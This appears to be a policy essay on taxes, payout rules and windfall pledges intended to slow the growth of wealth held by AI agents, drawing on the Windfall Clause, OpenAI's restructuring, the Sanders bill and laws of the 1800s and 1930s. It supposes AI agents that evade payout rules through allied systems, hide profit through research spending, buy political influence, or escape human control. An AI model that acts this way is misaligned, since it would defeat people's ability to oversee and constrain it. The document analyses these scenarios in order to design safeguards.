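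### Laws and proposals

South Korea's 2017 cut to a tax credit for companies that invest in automation is often called the first robot tax. If such a credit fell from 5% to 3%, a machine priced at 100 would cost its buyer 97 instead of 95, which is like adding a purchase tax of about 2%. Faivre and Cen cite research that found South Korea's cut might be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The European Parliament also rejected a robot tax in 2017.

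Bill Gates popularized the robot tax in 2017, arguing that it should replace the taxes that displaced workers used to pay. Rebelo and colleagues disagree with his reasoning because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

Recent US proposals mostly aim to raise money or repair damage. Faivre and Cen report that Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, and that Senator Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to data centres' energy use. Senator Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit tax incentives for data centres or attach conditions to them. The limits on incentives come closest to a compute tax because they raise the cost of adding computing power.

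Companies can usually deduct the interest on money they borrow. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor in Texas, has suggested to a US senator's staff that the government end or phase out this deduction for investments in AI and robots. That would slow companies that expand with borrowed money, but it would have little effect on an AI-run company that paid for its growth out of profits.

### Defining robots and counting chips

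A tax meant to protect workers has to distinguish machines that replace them from machines that make them more productive. The economist Spencer Bastani told Transformer that this is hard in practice, and the same machine may do both. A tax to slow accumulation can ignore the distinction, because a robot adds to its owner's wealth either way. But legislators would still have to define which machines count as robots. A narrow definition would encourage companies to redesign their machines to avoid the tax, while a broad one would turn it into a general tax on equipment.

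Advanced AI chips are easier to identify, and cloud providers already record how much computing their customers use. Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on the number of calculations might be easier to audit than a token tax, but they object that it would not track the value of AI output. If better software produced the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, the tax would fall by half.

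A tax on chip purchases would have a related problem. Better software lets each chip earn more, so a rate that was high enough one year might be too low the next.

Counting chips is also easier than finding out what they are used for. Faivre and Cen similarly point out that utilities can measure electricity precisely, but that the share used for AI is hard to determine. They ask, for example, whether electricity for a search engine counts if the results later help to train a model. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the developer, the business that uses the AI or the owner of the data centre should pay the tax.

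The same chip might serve a hospital in the morning and an AI agent's investment fund in the afternoon. A 52% tax on all chips would slow both the hospital and the fund. A tax only on AI-held chips would require officials to know who controls each chip.

A chip tax also slows growth less as chips become a smaller share of what AI agents buy. If chips made up 30% of an agent's purchases and it kept buying the same mix, a 100% chip tax would raise its total costs by 30%. Without depreciation, its growth rate would fall from 20% to only about 15.4%.

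## Can promises to share windfalls, or taxes paid in shares, do the same work?

The taxes described so far take money that an AI agent could have reinvested. AI companies could instead promise to give away part of any enormous profits, or a government could collect its tax in company shares rather than cash. Either approach could make the public much richer but might barely slow the companies' growth.

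### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known promise of this kind. Well before extreme profits were a realistic prospect, an AI company would sign a contract to donate a rising share of its profits once they passed a certain fraction of world output. The threshold depends on world output because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

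O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above about 1% of world output as a windfall, and found no company in history that had earned that much. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06%.

The illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher.

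Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion. That comes to $24.12 billion plus $464 billion. The total, $488.12 billion, is just under 10% of its profit.

For a company that reinvests everything else, the clause works like a capital income tax. The table shows its effect on a company that earns 20% on its assets and pays no other tax.

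| Profits as a share of world output | Donation as a share of profits | Company grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 19.8% |
| 2% | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 43.6% | 11.3% |

The break-even capital income tax rate in the 30-year example was 85%, so even a company that earned half of world output would keep gaining share under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to keep signatories competitive, and specifically to avoid cutting reinvestment too far, rather than to slow compounding.

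The threshold also applies to each company separately. If 100 independent AI-run companies each earned 0.1% of world output, they would owe nothing, while a single company with the same total profits would owe 18% of those profits.

### Growth without reported profit

The clause applies to the pre-tax profit shown in a company's financial statements, and a company can grow quickly while reporting very little profit.

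Buying chips would not hide much profit, because full expensing applies only to taxable profit, and financial statements spread the cost of chips over several years. Research spending could hide more, because American accounting rules generally count it as a cost in the year the company pays for it. If an AI-run company would have earned 2% of world output but spent nearly all of that on developing better models, it might report a profit of only 0.1% of world output and owe nothing. A company that cut its prices to win customers from rivals could also report little profit while it expanded.

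O'Keefe and colleagues worried about a related problem, that companies might make unnecessary investments to keep their profits low. They answer that the brackets always leave a company with more money when it earns more, so it has no reason to waste any. This is a good answer for a company that wants to pay its shareholders, but an AI agent that wants to grow would spend the money on research anyway, and doing so would also let it avoid the donation.

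One alternative they suggest, basing the donation on a company's market value, would close much of this gap, because market value is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders. They note the drawback that a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. But this would help slow compounding, since the clause would work like a progressive wealth tax and cover companies that reinvested everything.

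### Why a company might sign

A company might accept the clause because an unlikely payment in the distant future costs little today. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs $649 million today, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

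In return, the company might gain goodwill and find it easier to recruit researchers who care about its social effects. It might also face less risk of harsh regulation or expropriation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could lawfully agree to the clause in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, because courts there judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it.

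Promises to share windfalls may also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies racing to develop transformative AI. In the model, when no company has a clear lead, a windfall clause can often make development safer while raising every company's expected payoff. This gives competitors a reason to sign together, but only if they sign early.

The cost of the promise rises steeply as a windfall becomes more likely. If the same company had a 50% chance of a windfall and payments began in ten years, the promise would cost about $850 billion in present value, roughly 1,300 times as much. The companies most likely to have a windfall would therefore have the strongest reason to refuse to make it.

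### Who would enforce the promise?

The company would make the contract with an organisation that distributes the money, and that organisation could sue if the company refused to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to treat the promise as binding, partly because those courts have traditionally favoured charitable pledges. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law, is more doubtful that a court could offer an adequate remedy.

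Some forms of evasion look manageable. The contract could count subsidiaries' profits, for example, and the proceeds of selling a valuable AI system would count as profit. It would be harder to enforce the contract against a company with a windfall, because it would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues fear it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or win in court with better technology. They suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation, but the company would have to honour that promise as well.

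"The Windfall Clause" accepts that taxes have advantages, including democratic legitimacy and the state's power to collect. It favours a promise by companies to share windfalls, partly because this needs the consent of only a few companies and could pay people in countries that have no AI industry to tax.

### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made the most prominent commitment of this sort. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. An investor who contributed $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI negotiated the limits for later investors one by one. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was a single-digit multiple.

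The cap limited what investors could take out but not what the company could reinvest. It would also have been slow to affect the first investors, since money growing at 20% a year takes about 25 years to multiply by 100.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary stock. It said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. According to Fortune (2025), Altman argued that access to more capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier.

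OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires compound growth of about 17% a year.

The Foundation may have gained from the exchange if OpenAI is moderately successful, because it owns a large stake now instead of waiting for investors to reach the caps on their returns. If OpenAI becomes extraordinarily successful, however, the old structure would have sent all returns above the caps to the nonprofit, while investors now keep their full share of any further gain. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) describes the Foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against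 risks from AI.

OpenAI could make this change because it was free to renegotiate its own structure, subject to legal oversight. Taylor, who chairs the board, says OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and changed its plans as a result. So public officials had some power to protect the original purpose, but they did not preserve the cap.

The Foundation's control of the company matters more for slowing growth than its 26% stake. It appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time, so it could in principle choose a board that reinvested less. But at the time of the change, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation also has a reason to favour growth, because it has more to give away when the company is worth more.

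Founders' personal pledges have even less effect. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise, without being legally bound, to give away most of their fortunes, and the Founders Pledge, which binds entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Such gifts can do a lot of good, but when a founder gives shares to a charity, the company keeps all its assets, and its managers can reinvest as much as before.

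### Diluting the owners

A tax paid in shares doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. In 2021, Altman proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their value each year, payable in shares.

The tax works by dilution. If a company has 1,000 shares, it gives a public fund 2.5% of the company by issuing about 26 new ones, and the original owners' share falls to 97.5%. If it does this every year for ten years, they are left with 0.975^10, or about 78%. The table shows a company that starts with a value of 100 and grows by 20% a year, assuming the fund keeps its shares.

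| Year | Value of the company | Original owners' part | Public fund's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 0 |
| 10 | 619 | 481 (78%) | 138 (22%) |
| 20 | 3,834 | 2,311 (60%) | 1,523 (40%) |
| 30 | 23,738 | 11,106 (47%) | 12,631 (53%) |

A tax paid in shares takes no cash out of the company, so its growth doesn't change and the public's shares grow with it. If the company instead paid the same 2.5% in cash at the end of each year, it would be worth 481 after ten years. That is what the original owners have in the table, so they lose the same amount either way.

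In the 30-year example, a 2.5% cash tax on AI-held wealth delayed when AI agents held half of all wealth from year 30 to year 35. A tax paid in shares would not delay this if AI managers still decided what the companies did with their assets. The public would own more than half of each taxed company by year 30, but the assets would still count as AI-held wealth.

The tax would be more effective against AI agents that owned shares in companies they didn't run. Dilution would cut the growth of their holdings from 20% to 17% a year, if people controlled the shares in the public fund.

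An article in the online magazine Reboot argues that taxing companies in new shares would avoid the difficulty of valuing rich people's illiquid assets. A government can take 2.5% of a company's shares without knowing what they are worth. A company can also pay the tax when it has no cash left or reports no profit, so spending its profits on research would be a much less effective way to escape this tax than to escape the Windfall Clause.

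### Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax and the Sanders bill

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that companies developing generative AI make a single payment in shares. They see it partly as compensation, because the companies trained their models on millions of copyrighted works, often without permission.

In a later article, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that governments don't have to collect taxes in money. In 1929, the US Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into Chesapeake Bay to support future harvests. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that governments could collect taxes in company shares on the same principle.

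Senator Sanders used their idea in the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced in June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in newly issued shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales, and Newsday notes that companies reaching it later would also have to pay. Companies with both AI and non-AI businesses would have to separate them.

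American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis, says the "50% tax" equals 50% of a company's outstanding equity. But if a company with 100 shares issued another 50, the public would own only a third of it. The company would have to issue another 100 to reach the 50% public ownership that Sanders describes.

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% yearly distribution would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each person in the country.

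The distribution could slow the companies' growth, depending on where the money came from. If a company earned 20% and paid all its shareholders a dividend worth 5% of its value, it would grow by 15%. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the fund could also raise money by regularly selling some of its shares. The buyers would then supply the cash, and the company would still grow by 20%. The fund would lose some of its votes with each sale.

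Critics say the tax would discourage investment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reports that the government could also tax shares issued after the first payment. If a company had to give the public one share for every share it sold to new investors, those investors would get only half of what their money would otherwise buy. This could seriously slow a young company that needs outside capital. The tax would mostly spare an AI-run company that compounds its wealth by reinvesting its own profits, because it would not be selling new shares.

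### Shares that carry control

Public ownership can slow a company only if the public can influence how much the company reinvests. Sanders intends the shares to give the public that influence. An independent commission would vote them and could block decisions it considered harmful. His office says the public needs "the ability to slow it down". Sanders also calls for equal public representation on company boards in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

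If the commission persuaded a company that earned 20% to pay out 85% of its earnings, the company's growth would fall to 3%, just as it would under the 85% break-even tax. But half of the payout would go to the other shareholders, and any AI agents among them could keep compounding their wealth by reinvesting it elsewhere.

Equal representation also makes it easier to block a decision than to force one. The commission could vote against a merger or a new data centre, but it might not be able to force a large dividend if the other directors refused. It would depend on the company's managers for information. If those managers were AI systems, the commission might find it very hard to tell an investment that people needed from one that mainly made the company more powerful.

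Altman's yearly tax would transfer control much more slowly. Even if its shares carried votes, the public fund would not own a majority until the 28th year, and without votes it would never gain any control. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend nonvoting shares for a version of their clause paid in stock, to avoid legal problems with large voting stakes. They accept that this would leave control of advanced AI in private hands.

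A smaller stake would have even less effect. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) describes a plan for AI companies to donate shares to a public fund. Some industry sources expect a stake of between 1% and 5%. In the 30-year example, a single transfer of 5% would delay the halfway point by about four months, even if people took complete control of those assets.

### Public stakes and political incentives

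Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who support a compulsory tax, argue that this administration or the next could cancel a negotiated donation of shares without giving the public any say. They also regard the plan as a form of corruption, in which companies offer shares to delay regulation. A donation wouldn't require taxpayers' money, but Fortune reports that the government would probably still need approval from Congress to hold the shares.

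A law would be harder to reverse than a private bargain. The Sanders bill also borrows features from the Federal Reserve to protect the fund from political pressure. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A later Congress could still change the law or sell the shares. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Columbia Gorge News reports that other critics expect the bill to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad.

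A government that owned a large stake in AI companies would have its own reason to want them to grow. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* notes concern about how public shareholdings would affect a government's incentives to regulate. The same concern applies to slowing growth. Suppose the fund owns shares worth 100 in a company that earns 20% a year. If the company pays out 17% of its value each year, the fund receives 17 in the first year, and the payment grows by 3% a year. If it pays out only 5%, the fund receives 5 in the first year, but the payment grows by 15% a year. After about 11 years, the annual payment is larger under the lower payout rate, and after 30 years it is eight times as large.

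A commission that cared about citizens' future income would therefore have good reason to let the company keep most of its profits. It would also face pressure if the company did badly. If AI companies lost half their value, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 a person to about $500. People who relied on the money would probably want the government to help the companies recover, even though Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses.

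## Have laws limited reinvestment before, and did they work?

A government that profits from an AI company's growth may not vote for large dividends, but a law could require them, which would directly lower the reinvestment rate. Britain and the United States have limited reinvestment in several ways since 1800, and some owners kept less as a result. But none of these laws would do much to slow an AI-run company that put everything it earned into new machines.

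### A minimum spending rate

Trammell and Patel suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum amount each year, so that the keenest savers' wealth can't outgrow everyone else's. If the government confiscated whatever a person should have spent but didn't, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. They call the idea "somewhat ham-fisted" but expect it to limit inequality if enforced. They also like that it is simple and that politicians needn't call it a tax. A government could instead set the minimum over a whole lifetime by capping inheritances, though a cap would not bind an AI agent that never died.

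The law could define the minimum payout as a share of income or of assets. In the 30-year example, the break-even payout equals the break-even tax, at 85% of an AI agent's income or 17% of its opening assets.

Under a payout rule, unlike a tax, the owner chooses where the money goes. A rich person can comply by living more comfortably, but an AI agent with nothing to consume would look for spending that helped it grow. Trammell and Patel warn that some owners might "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. If half of the agent's required 17% went to research that earned as much as its other investments, its wealth would still grow by 11.5% a year.

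### The 5% rule for foundations

American law requires private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one person, family or company, to pay out a minimum amount each year. Congress introduced the rule in 1969, and the minimum is now 5% of a foundation's investment assets.

A foundation that pays out the required 5% a year stays the same size if it earns 5%, but still grows by 15% if it earns 20%. If the rule applied to all AI-held wealth in the 30-year example, and none of the money came back to AI agents, it would delay the halfway point by 12 years, as a 5% wealth tax would. Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be so high that the 5% minimum will be "close to meaningless" unless Congress raises it.

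The original rule would have done more to limit growth when returns were high. Until 1981, a foundation had to pay out all its ordinary income, such as interest and dividends, if that income exceeded the percentage minimum. A foundation that earned dividends worth 20% of its assets would have had to give them all away. But the income test left out long-term capital gains, so a foundation that held rising shares could still have grown.

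Foundations can also meet the 5% minimum without giving that much to working charities. Reasonable administrative costs count towards it, and so do grants to donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants, and federal law sets no deadline for paying the money out. If a foundation with 100 earns 20, spends 1 on salaries and offices and moves 4 into a donor-advised fund, it ends the year with 115 and the fund has 4. The foundation has met the minimum, but together they hold 19% more than it started with.

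### Thellusson's will and the Accumulations Act

The oldest of these laws was a response to a plan to compound a fortune across generations. The English merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, leaving land worth about £5,000 a year and more than £600,000 in other property. According to *Thellusson v Woodford*, an encyclopedia article on the resulting lawsuit, his will directed trustees to accumulate the income until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild alive at his death had died.

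The £600,000 would have grown to about £18 million in 70 years if it had earned 5% a year and the trustees had reinvested everything. The courts upheld the will. *The Rule Against Accumulation*, a chapter in a property law textbook, explains that owners at the time could order trustees to accumulate income for as long as the law let them tie up the property itself.

Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which set a separate and usually shorter limit. The New Law Journal lists among the permitted periods the lifetime of the settlor (the person who puts property into the trust) and the 21 years after the settlor's death. At a 5% return, 21 years of accumulation would have turned Thellusson's £600,000 into about £1.7 million.

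The limit did not apply to his own will. The version in the *Law of Property Act 1925* covered only documents made on or after 28 July 1800, and it exempted income from timber. Parliament was stricter about land. If income was being saved solely to buy land, the *Accumulations Act, 1892* (Irish Statute Book) let trustees save it only while the people who would otherwise have received it were children.

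The Estates Gazette explains that if a trust directed its trustees to accumulate income for longer than the law allowed, the direction was void only for the excess period. Once the permitted period ended, the trustees could no longer add income to the fund, but the trust did not have to close and they kept the capital they had already accumulated.

Legal costs, rather than the Act, kept Thellusson's fortune from becoming enormous. Litigation over the estate continued until 1859 and was so expensive that his heirs received little more than he had left. The case therefore doesn't show what the Act achieved.

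The Act would also have done little to slow the growth of AI-held wealth. At a 20% return, wealth grows as much in under six years as it does in 21 years at 5%. In the 30-year example, AI agents that could accumulate wealth freely for 21 years would own about 20% of all wealth when the limit took effect. If the law treated an AI system as the settlor, a limit based on the settlor's lifetime might never take effect.

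A trust could also grow without accumulating any income. Trust law generally treats a rise in share prices as capital, so trustees who held shares in a company that kept its profits would have had little income to pay out.

England and Wales have since dropped the limit for most new trusts. HMRC's *Trusts, Settlements and Estates Manual*, written for staff of the UK tax authority, says that non-charitable trusts created since April 2010 can accumulate income for as long as they last. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, which made the change, generally allows a trust to last 125 years. At a 5% annual return, a fortune grows to about 445 times its original size in 125 years, compared with 2.8 times in 21 years.

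### The American tax on undistributed profits

The Accumulations Act covered trusts but left companies free to keep their profits. In 1936, the United States tried to reduce the share of profits that nearly all companies kept. In *Tax, Corporate Governance, and Norms*, Bank traces the idea to a 1932 memorandum in which Franklin Roosevelt's advisers partly blamed the Depression on "corporate hoarding". As president, Roosevelt took up the idea when a court ruling and an early payment to war veterans left the government $620 million short.

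He also wanted to stop rich shareholders from avoiding personal income tax by leaving profits inside their companies. The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1936* (1936) includes a Treasury estimate that this avoidance would cost the government more than $1.3 billion in 1936 alone.

Roosevelt proposed replacing the corporate income tax with a tax on undistributed profits. Congress kept the existing tax and added a surtax on the profits a company retained. The rate was 7% on retained profits up to a tenth of the company's total profits, 12% on the next tenth, 17% on the next fifth, 22% on the fifth after that and 27% on the rest.

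The table applies this schedule to a company that earns 20% on its assets after ordinary corporate tax.

| Share of profits kept | Surtax as a share of profits | Company grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| 60% | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |

A company that wanted only to grow would have kept all its profits, because even at the surtax's top rate it could invest 73 cents of each extra dollar it kept. In the 30-year example, AI agents would reach half of all wealth in year 39 under the surtax, instead of year 30.

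### How companies responded

Most companies in the 1930s had shareholders who were happy to receive dividends, so even moderate tax rates had an effect. *Internal Finance and Investment* (Calomiris and Hubbard, 1993) reports that the average share of profits retained fell from 23% in 1935 to 15.1% in 1936, and from 19.8% to 4.9% among companies with assets above $50 million. George Lent concluded in a 1948 study, cited by Bank, that the tax had raised dividends by a third.

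Another economist of the time, McIntyre, found no appreciable effect on dividends. *The Effect of the Undistributed Profits Tax* (1940), a note in *Econometrica*, objected that his chart seemed to show companies paying out far less than normal because of the tax. A tax on retained profits should encourage companies to pay out more, so this gives some reason to doubt his method. The fall in retention at the largest companies is stronger evidence, though a comparison of two years during a recovery can't show how much of the fall the tax caused.

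A large minority of companies paid the tax instead of changing their behaviour. Calomiris and Hubbard studied 273 publicly traded manufacturers and found that almost a quarter kept more than 40% of their profits, which put them in the 22% or 27% bracket. Many of these high retainers were in the growth industries of the day.

These companies had reason to avoid outside investors. In a sample of 64 companies with assets below $5 million, issuing ordinary shares cost between 20% and 27% of the amount raised. A company in the top bracket might therefore rather keep a dollar of profit and pay 27 cents of it in tax than pay the dollar out to shareholders and try to raise 73 cents by selling new shares.

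Calomiris and Hubbard compared companies' investment with their cash flow to find out whether access to cash affected investment. They used each company's market value relative to its book value to allow for differences in investment opportunities. They found that investment rose and fell with cash flow among companies that paid high surtax rates, but detected no such link among companies that paid larger dividends and less surtax.

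The tax was therefore probably better at slowing companies that depended on their own profits than those that could easily raise money elsewhere, because the latter could pay out their profits and then sell new shares. Suppose an AI-run company with assets of 100 earns 20, pays a dividend of 17 and sells 17 of new shares. Its original shareholders own a smaller part of it, but its assets have grown by 20%, and its AI managers control all of them. A payout rule meant to slow AI-held wealth would have to count a company's dividends minus any new money it raised.

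A company could also pay its shareholders in new shares and keep the cash. The Treasury suggested this, provided the shareholders owed tax on the shares. Bank reports that very few companies did it, because the law was uncertain.

### Why Congress abandoned the tax

The tax brought in $145 million in 1936 and $176 million in 1937. Business leaders campaigned against it from the start. Fifty-one witnesses from outside the government testified on the bill in the House of Representatives and 94 in the Senate, and most of them spoke mainly about this tax. After it passed, the National Association of Manufacturers organised letters telling shareholders that the tax, not business judgement, had forced companies to pay extra dividends.

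Small companies objected to the tax because they relied on retained profits to expand and repay bank loans, while large companies could borrow or sell shares more cheaply. Calomiris and Hubbard describe a 1937 survey in which one dominant company admitted that the tax had given it an advantage over smaller rivals, called this unfair and suggested repeal.

By 1938, the economy was in recession again. The House voted to keep a remnant of the tax, with rates of 20% on retained profits and 16% on profits paid out. The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1938* (1938) recommended ending the higher rate on retained profits and taxing larger companies at a flat 18%. The committee argued that a flat rate would be simpler and more certain, and it hoped the bill as a whole would encourage investment and reduce unemployment. Congress sharply reduced the tax in 1938 and let it expire at the end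 of 1939.

Bank's further explanation is that managers had long decided for themselves how much profit to keep, and businesspeople considered it prudent to retain 30 to 50 cents of every dollar. By contrast, shareholders and state laws already limited what managers could do in a merger, and Congress had met little protest when it tightened the tax rules for mergers two years earlier. He concludes that tax law can more easily reinforce an existing standard of corporate behaviour than create one.

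If he is right, a payout rule for AI-run companies might be easier to pass before investors and managers come to regard full reinvestment by AI systems as normal. But the technology companies that would probably own those systems already reinvest heavily, and they would have much the same objections as the manufacturers of 1936.

### The exemption for business needs

Congress kept a narrower tax on companies that accumulate profits without a good business reason. It began in 1913 by taxing shareholders on profits that their company had accumulated to help them avoid high personal tax rates. Congress later taxed the company instead. According to Bank, officials often failed to enforce the tax in its early years because they had to show the company's intent.

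In 1938, the Senate Finance Committee proposed to shift the burden of proof. Once the government had found an accumulation unreasonable, the company would have to prove that it wasn't trying to avoid tax. The committee expected reasonable enforcement of this rule to minimize avoidance.

The modern version, the accumulated earnings tax, takes 20% of profits that a company retains beyond the "reasonable needs of the business", which include expansion it can reasonably expect to undertake. A company that hoards cash with no plans for it may owe the tax, but one that spends all its profits on data centres can easily point to a business need. As Calomiris and Hubbard point out, the 1936 surtax had no such exemption. It also fell on profits that a company invested.

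A tax to slow compounding would have to cover spending on reasonable business needs, which the accumulated earnings tax exempts. Even then, a 20% rate would cut an AI-run company's growth only from 20% to 16%. Congress would also have to drop the test of whether a company keeps profits to help its shareholders avoid tax, because an AI manager might keep them simply to grow.

### Payments to allies and affiliates

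A payout slows the growth of AI-held wealth only if the money leaves AI control. Suppose two AI agents each have 100 and earn 20. If each pays 17 to the other, both obey a 17% payout rule and still grow by 20%.

Partial leaks matter too. If an agent earns r, pays out a share p of its assets and a fraction f of the payout ends up under the control of any AI system, AI-held wealth as a whole grows at

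r − p(1 − f)

If an agent earns a 20% return on its assets and pays out 17% of them, its assets grow by 3% when none of the payout comes back to it, 7.25% when a quarter does and 11.5% when half does. If a fraction f comes back, holding growth to 3% requires a payout of 17%/(1 − f). When f is 15%, that payout equals the agent's entire income, and above 15% the agent would have to start selling assets.

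The money could return to AI systems without any conspiracy. If people saved 15% of what they received and put those savings into funds run by AI systems, that alone would return 15% of the money. The people would own the new assets, but these would still be AI-held wealth because AI systems would manage them.

Congress faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1930s. Rich Americans could have one company pay dividends to a second company they also owned, which kept the money. The Senate Finance Committee called these second companies "incorporated pocketbooks" and noted that their retained earnings had been subject to a special surtax since 1934. Congress also cut the tax exemption for dividends between companies from 100% to 90% in 1935 and to 85% in 1936. With an 85% exemption and a 20% corporate tax rate, the second company would have owed only $3 on every $100 it received, so this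 change alone would have recovered little.

A payout rule for AI-held wealth would therefore need to limit which recipients count. It could exclude payments to any company, trust or fund whose investments an AI system directs, and count gifts to a charity only when the charity spends them. This would close the gap that donor-advised funds leave in the foundation rule. Regulators would also need to check ordinary purchases, since an agent could overpay an affiliate for computing time or research and report the full payment as spending.

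Such rules would still let the agent choose which people receive the money, and it could gain influence that way. Under a 17% rule, an agent with $1 trillion would have to give away $170 billion a year. It could favour politicians' home districts, or people who promised to oppose stricter laws. Even if its wealth grew no faster than everyone else's, it might become more powerful each year. Requiring equal payments to every citizen would remove that choice, but the rule would then effectively be a tax.

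## Who would owe the tax, and on what value?

As of 2026, no major legal system appears to treat AI as a person, so only the people, companies and trusts that own the assets could owe a tax on AI-held wealth. The government would have to value assets that might double in a year and never come up for sale.

### Three kinds of ownership

When a person or company uses an AI system to manage its assets, the owner would owe the tax. Suppose someone gives an AI manager $100 million and tells it to reinvest everything. If the government taxes AI-held wealth at 17% a year and leaves other wealth untaxed, the owner can save $17 million a year by claiming to make the decisions personally. To support that claim, they might approve every trade with a click. Officials could check how often the owner had rejected the AI's proposals, but the owner could stage a few refusals.

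An AI system might instead run a company whose shareholders never vote, or a trust whose beneficiaries only receive payments. The company or trust can owe tax on its income. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Transformer that he expects many technology companies to put autonomous AI systems inside corporate shells to limit their own liability. If he is right, governments could tax most such systems through the shell, without creating a new kind of legal person.

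An AI system owning property in its own name is still hypothetical. A system might control a cryptocurrency account by holding the password, but the law would not recognise it as the owner. A tax authority would have to find whoever deployed the system, or try to seize the assets without a taxpayer to bill.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have expressly ruled out AI personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee did the same in April 2026. Its state code no longer counts AI, software or any type of machine as a "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

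The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from giving AI the legal rights and duties of an individual or of any other legal person, such as a company. But a company that lets an AI system make its decisions is still a legal person. Idaho's law, *Personhood Status*, specifies that it does not revoke the legal status of companies the state already recognised.

These laws make it harder for owners to escape a tax by claiming that their AI owes it. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma defended it on related grounds, saying that companies should not be able to blame the AI for accidents. But the laws do little about who controls the wealth. A pending bill in Ohio would go further and ban AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Even then, a human director could follow the AI's advice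 every time.

None of the state laws has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years, or to review them if the science of AI minds changes. A state that later wanted to tax AI systems directly might first have to amend its ban.

### Should an AI system be a taxpayer?

Xavier Oberson, the Geneva professor who proposed taxing robots on the salaries they replace, has made the fullest case for treating AI systems as taxpayers. In *Taxing Robots* (2017), he argued that if the law made robots legal persons, they could have an "electronic ability to pay". In an OECD Yearbook article (2017), he proposed attributing that ability first to the robot's employer or owner, then recognising it in the robot itself as the technology develops.

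Oberson has since extended the idea to AI systems in general. Companies would first pay a tax for using AI in place of people. Later, an AI system could itself become a taxpayer if it met four conditions: autonomy, separate assets, identification and human control. He points out that legislators created the company as a separate legal person and then taxed its profits because it could pay.

Making an AI system a taxpayer would be useful if it built up assets that no person benefited from, because there would otherwise be nobody to bill. But the system would first need the right to own property, which would make it easier for it to accumulate wealth. Requiring taxpayers to be under human control would also exclude any system that had escaped that control, even though a government would have the most reason to tax it.

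Oberson also suggests taxing the payments that pass through an AI system, with software collecting the tax on each transaction. This would be easy to automate, but it would do little to slow compounding for an agent that bought shares and held them for decades.

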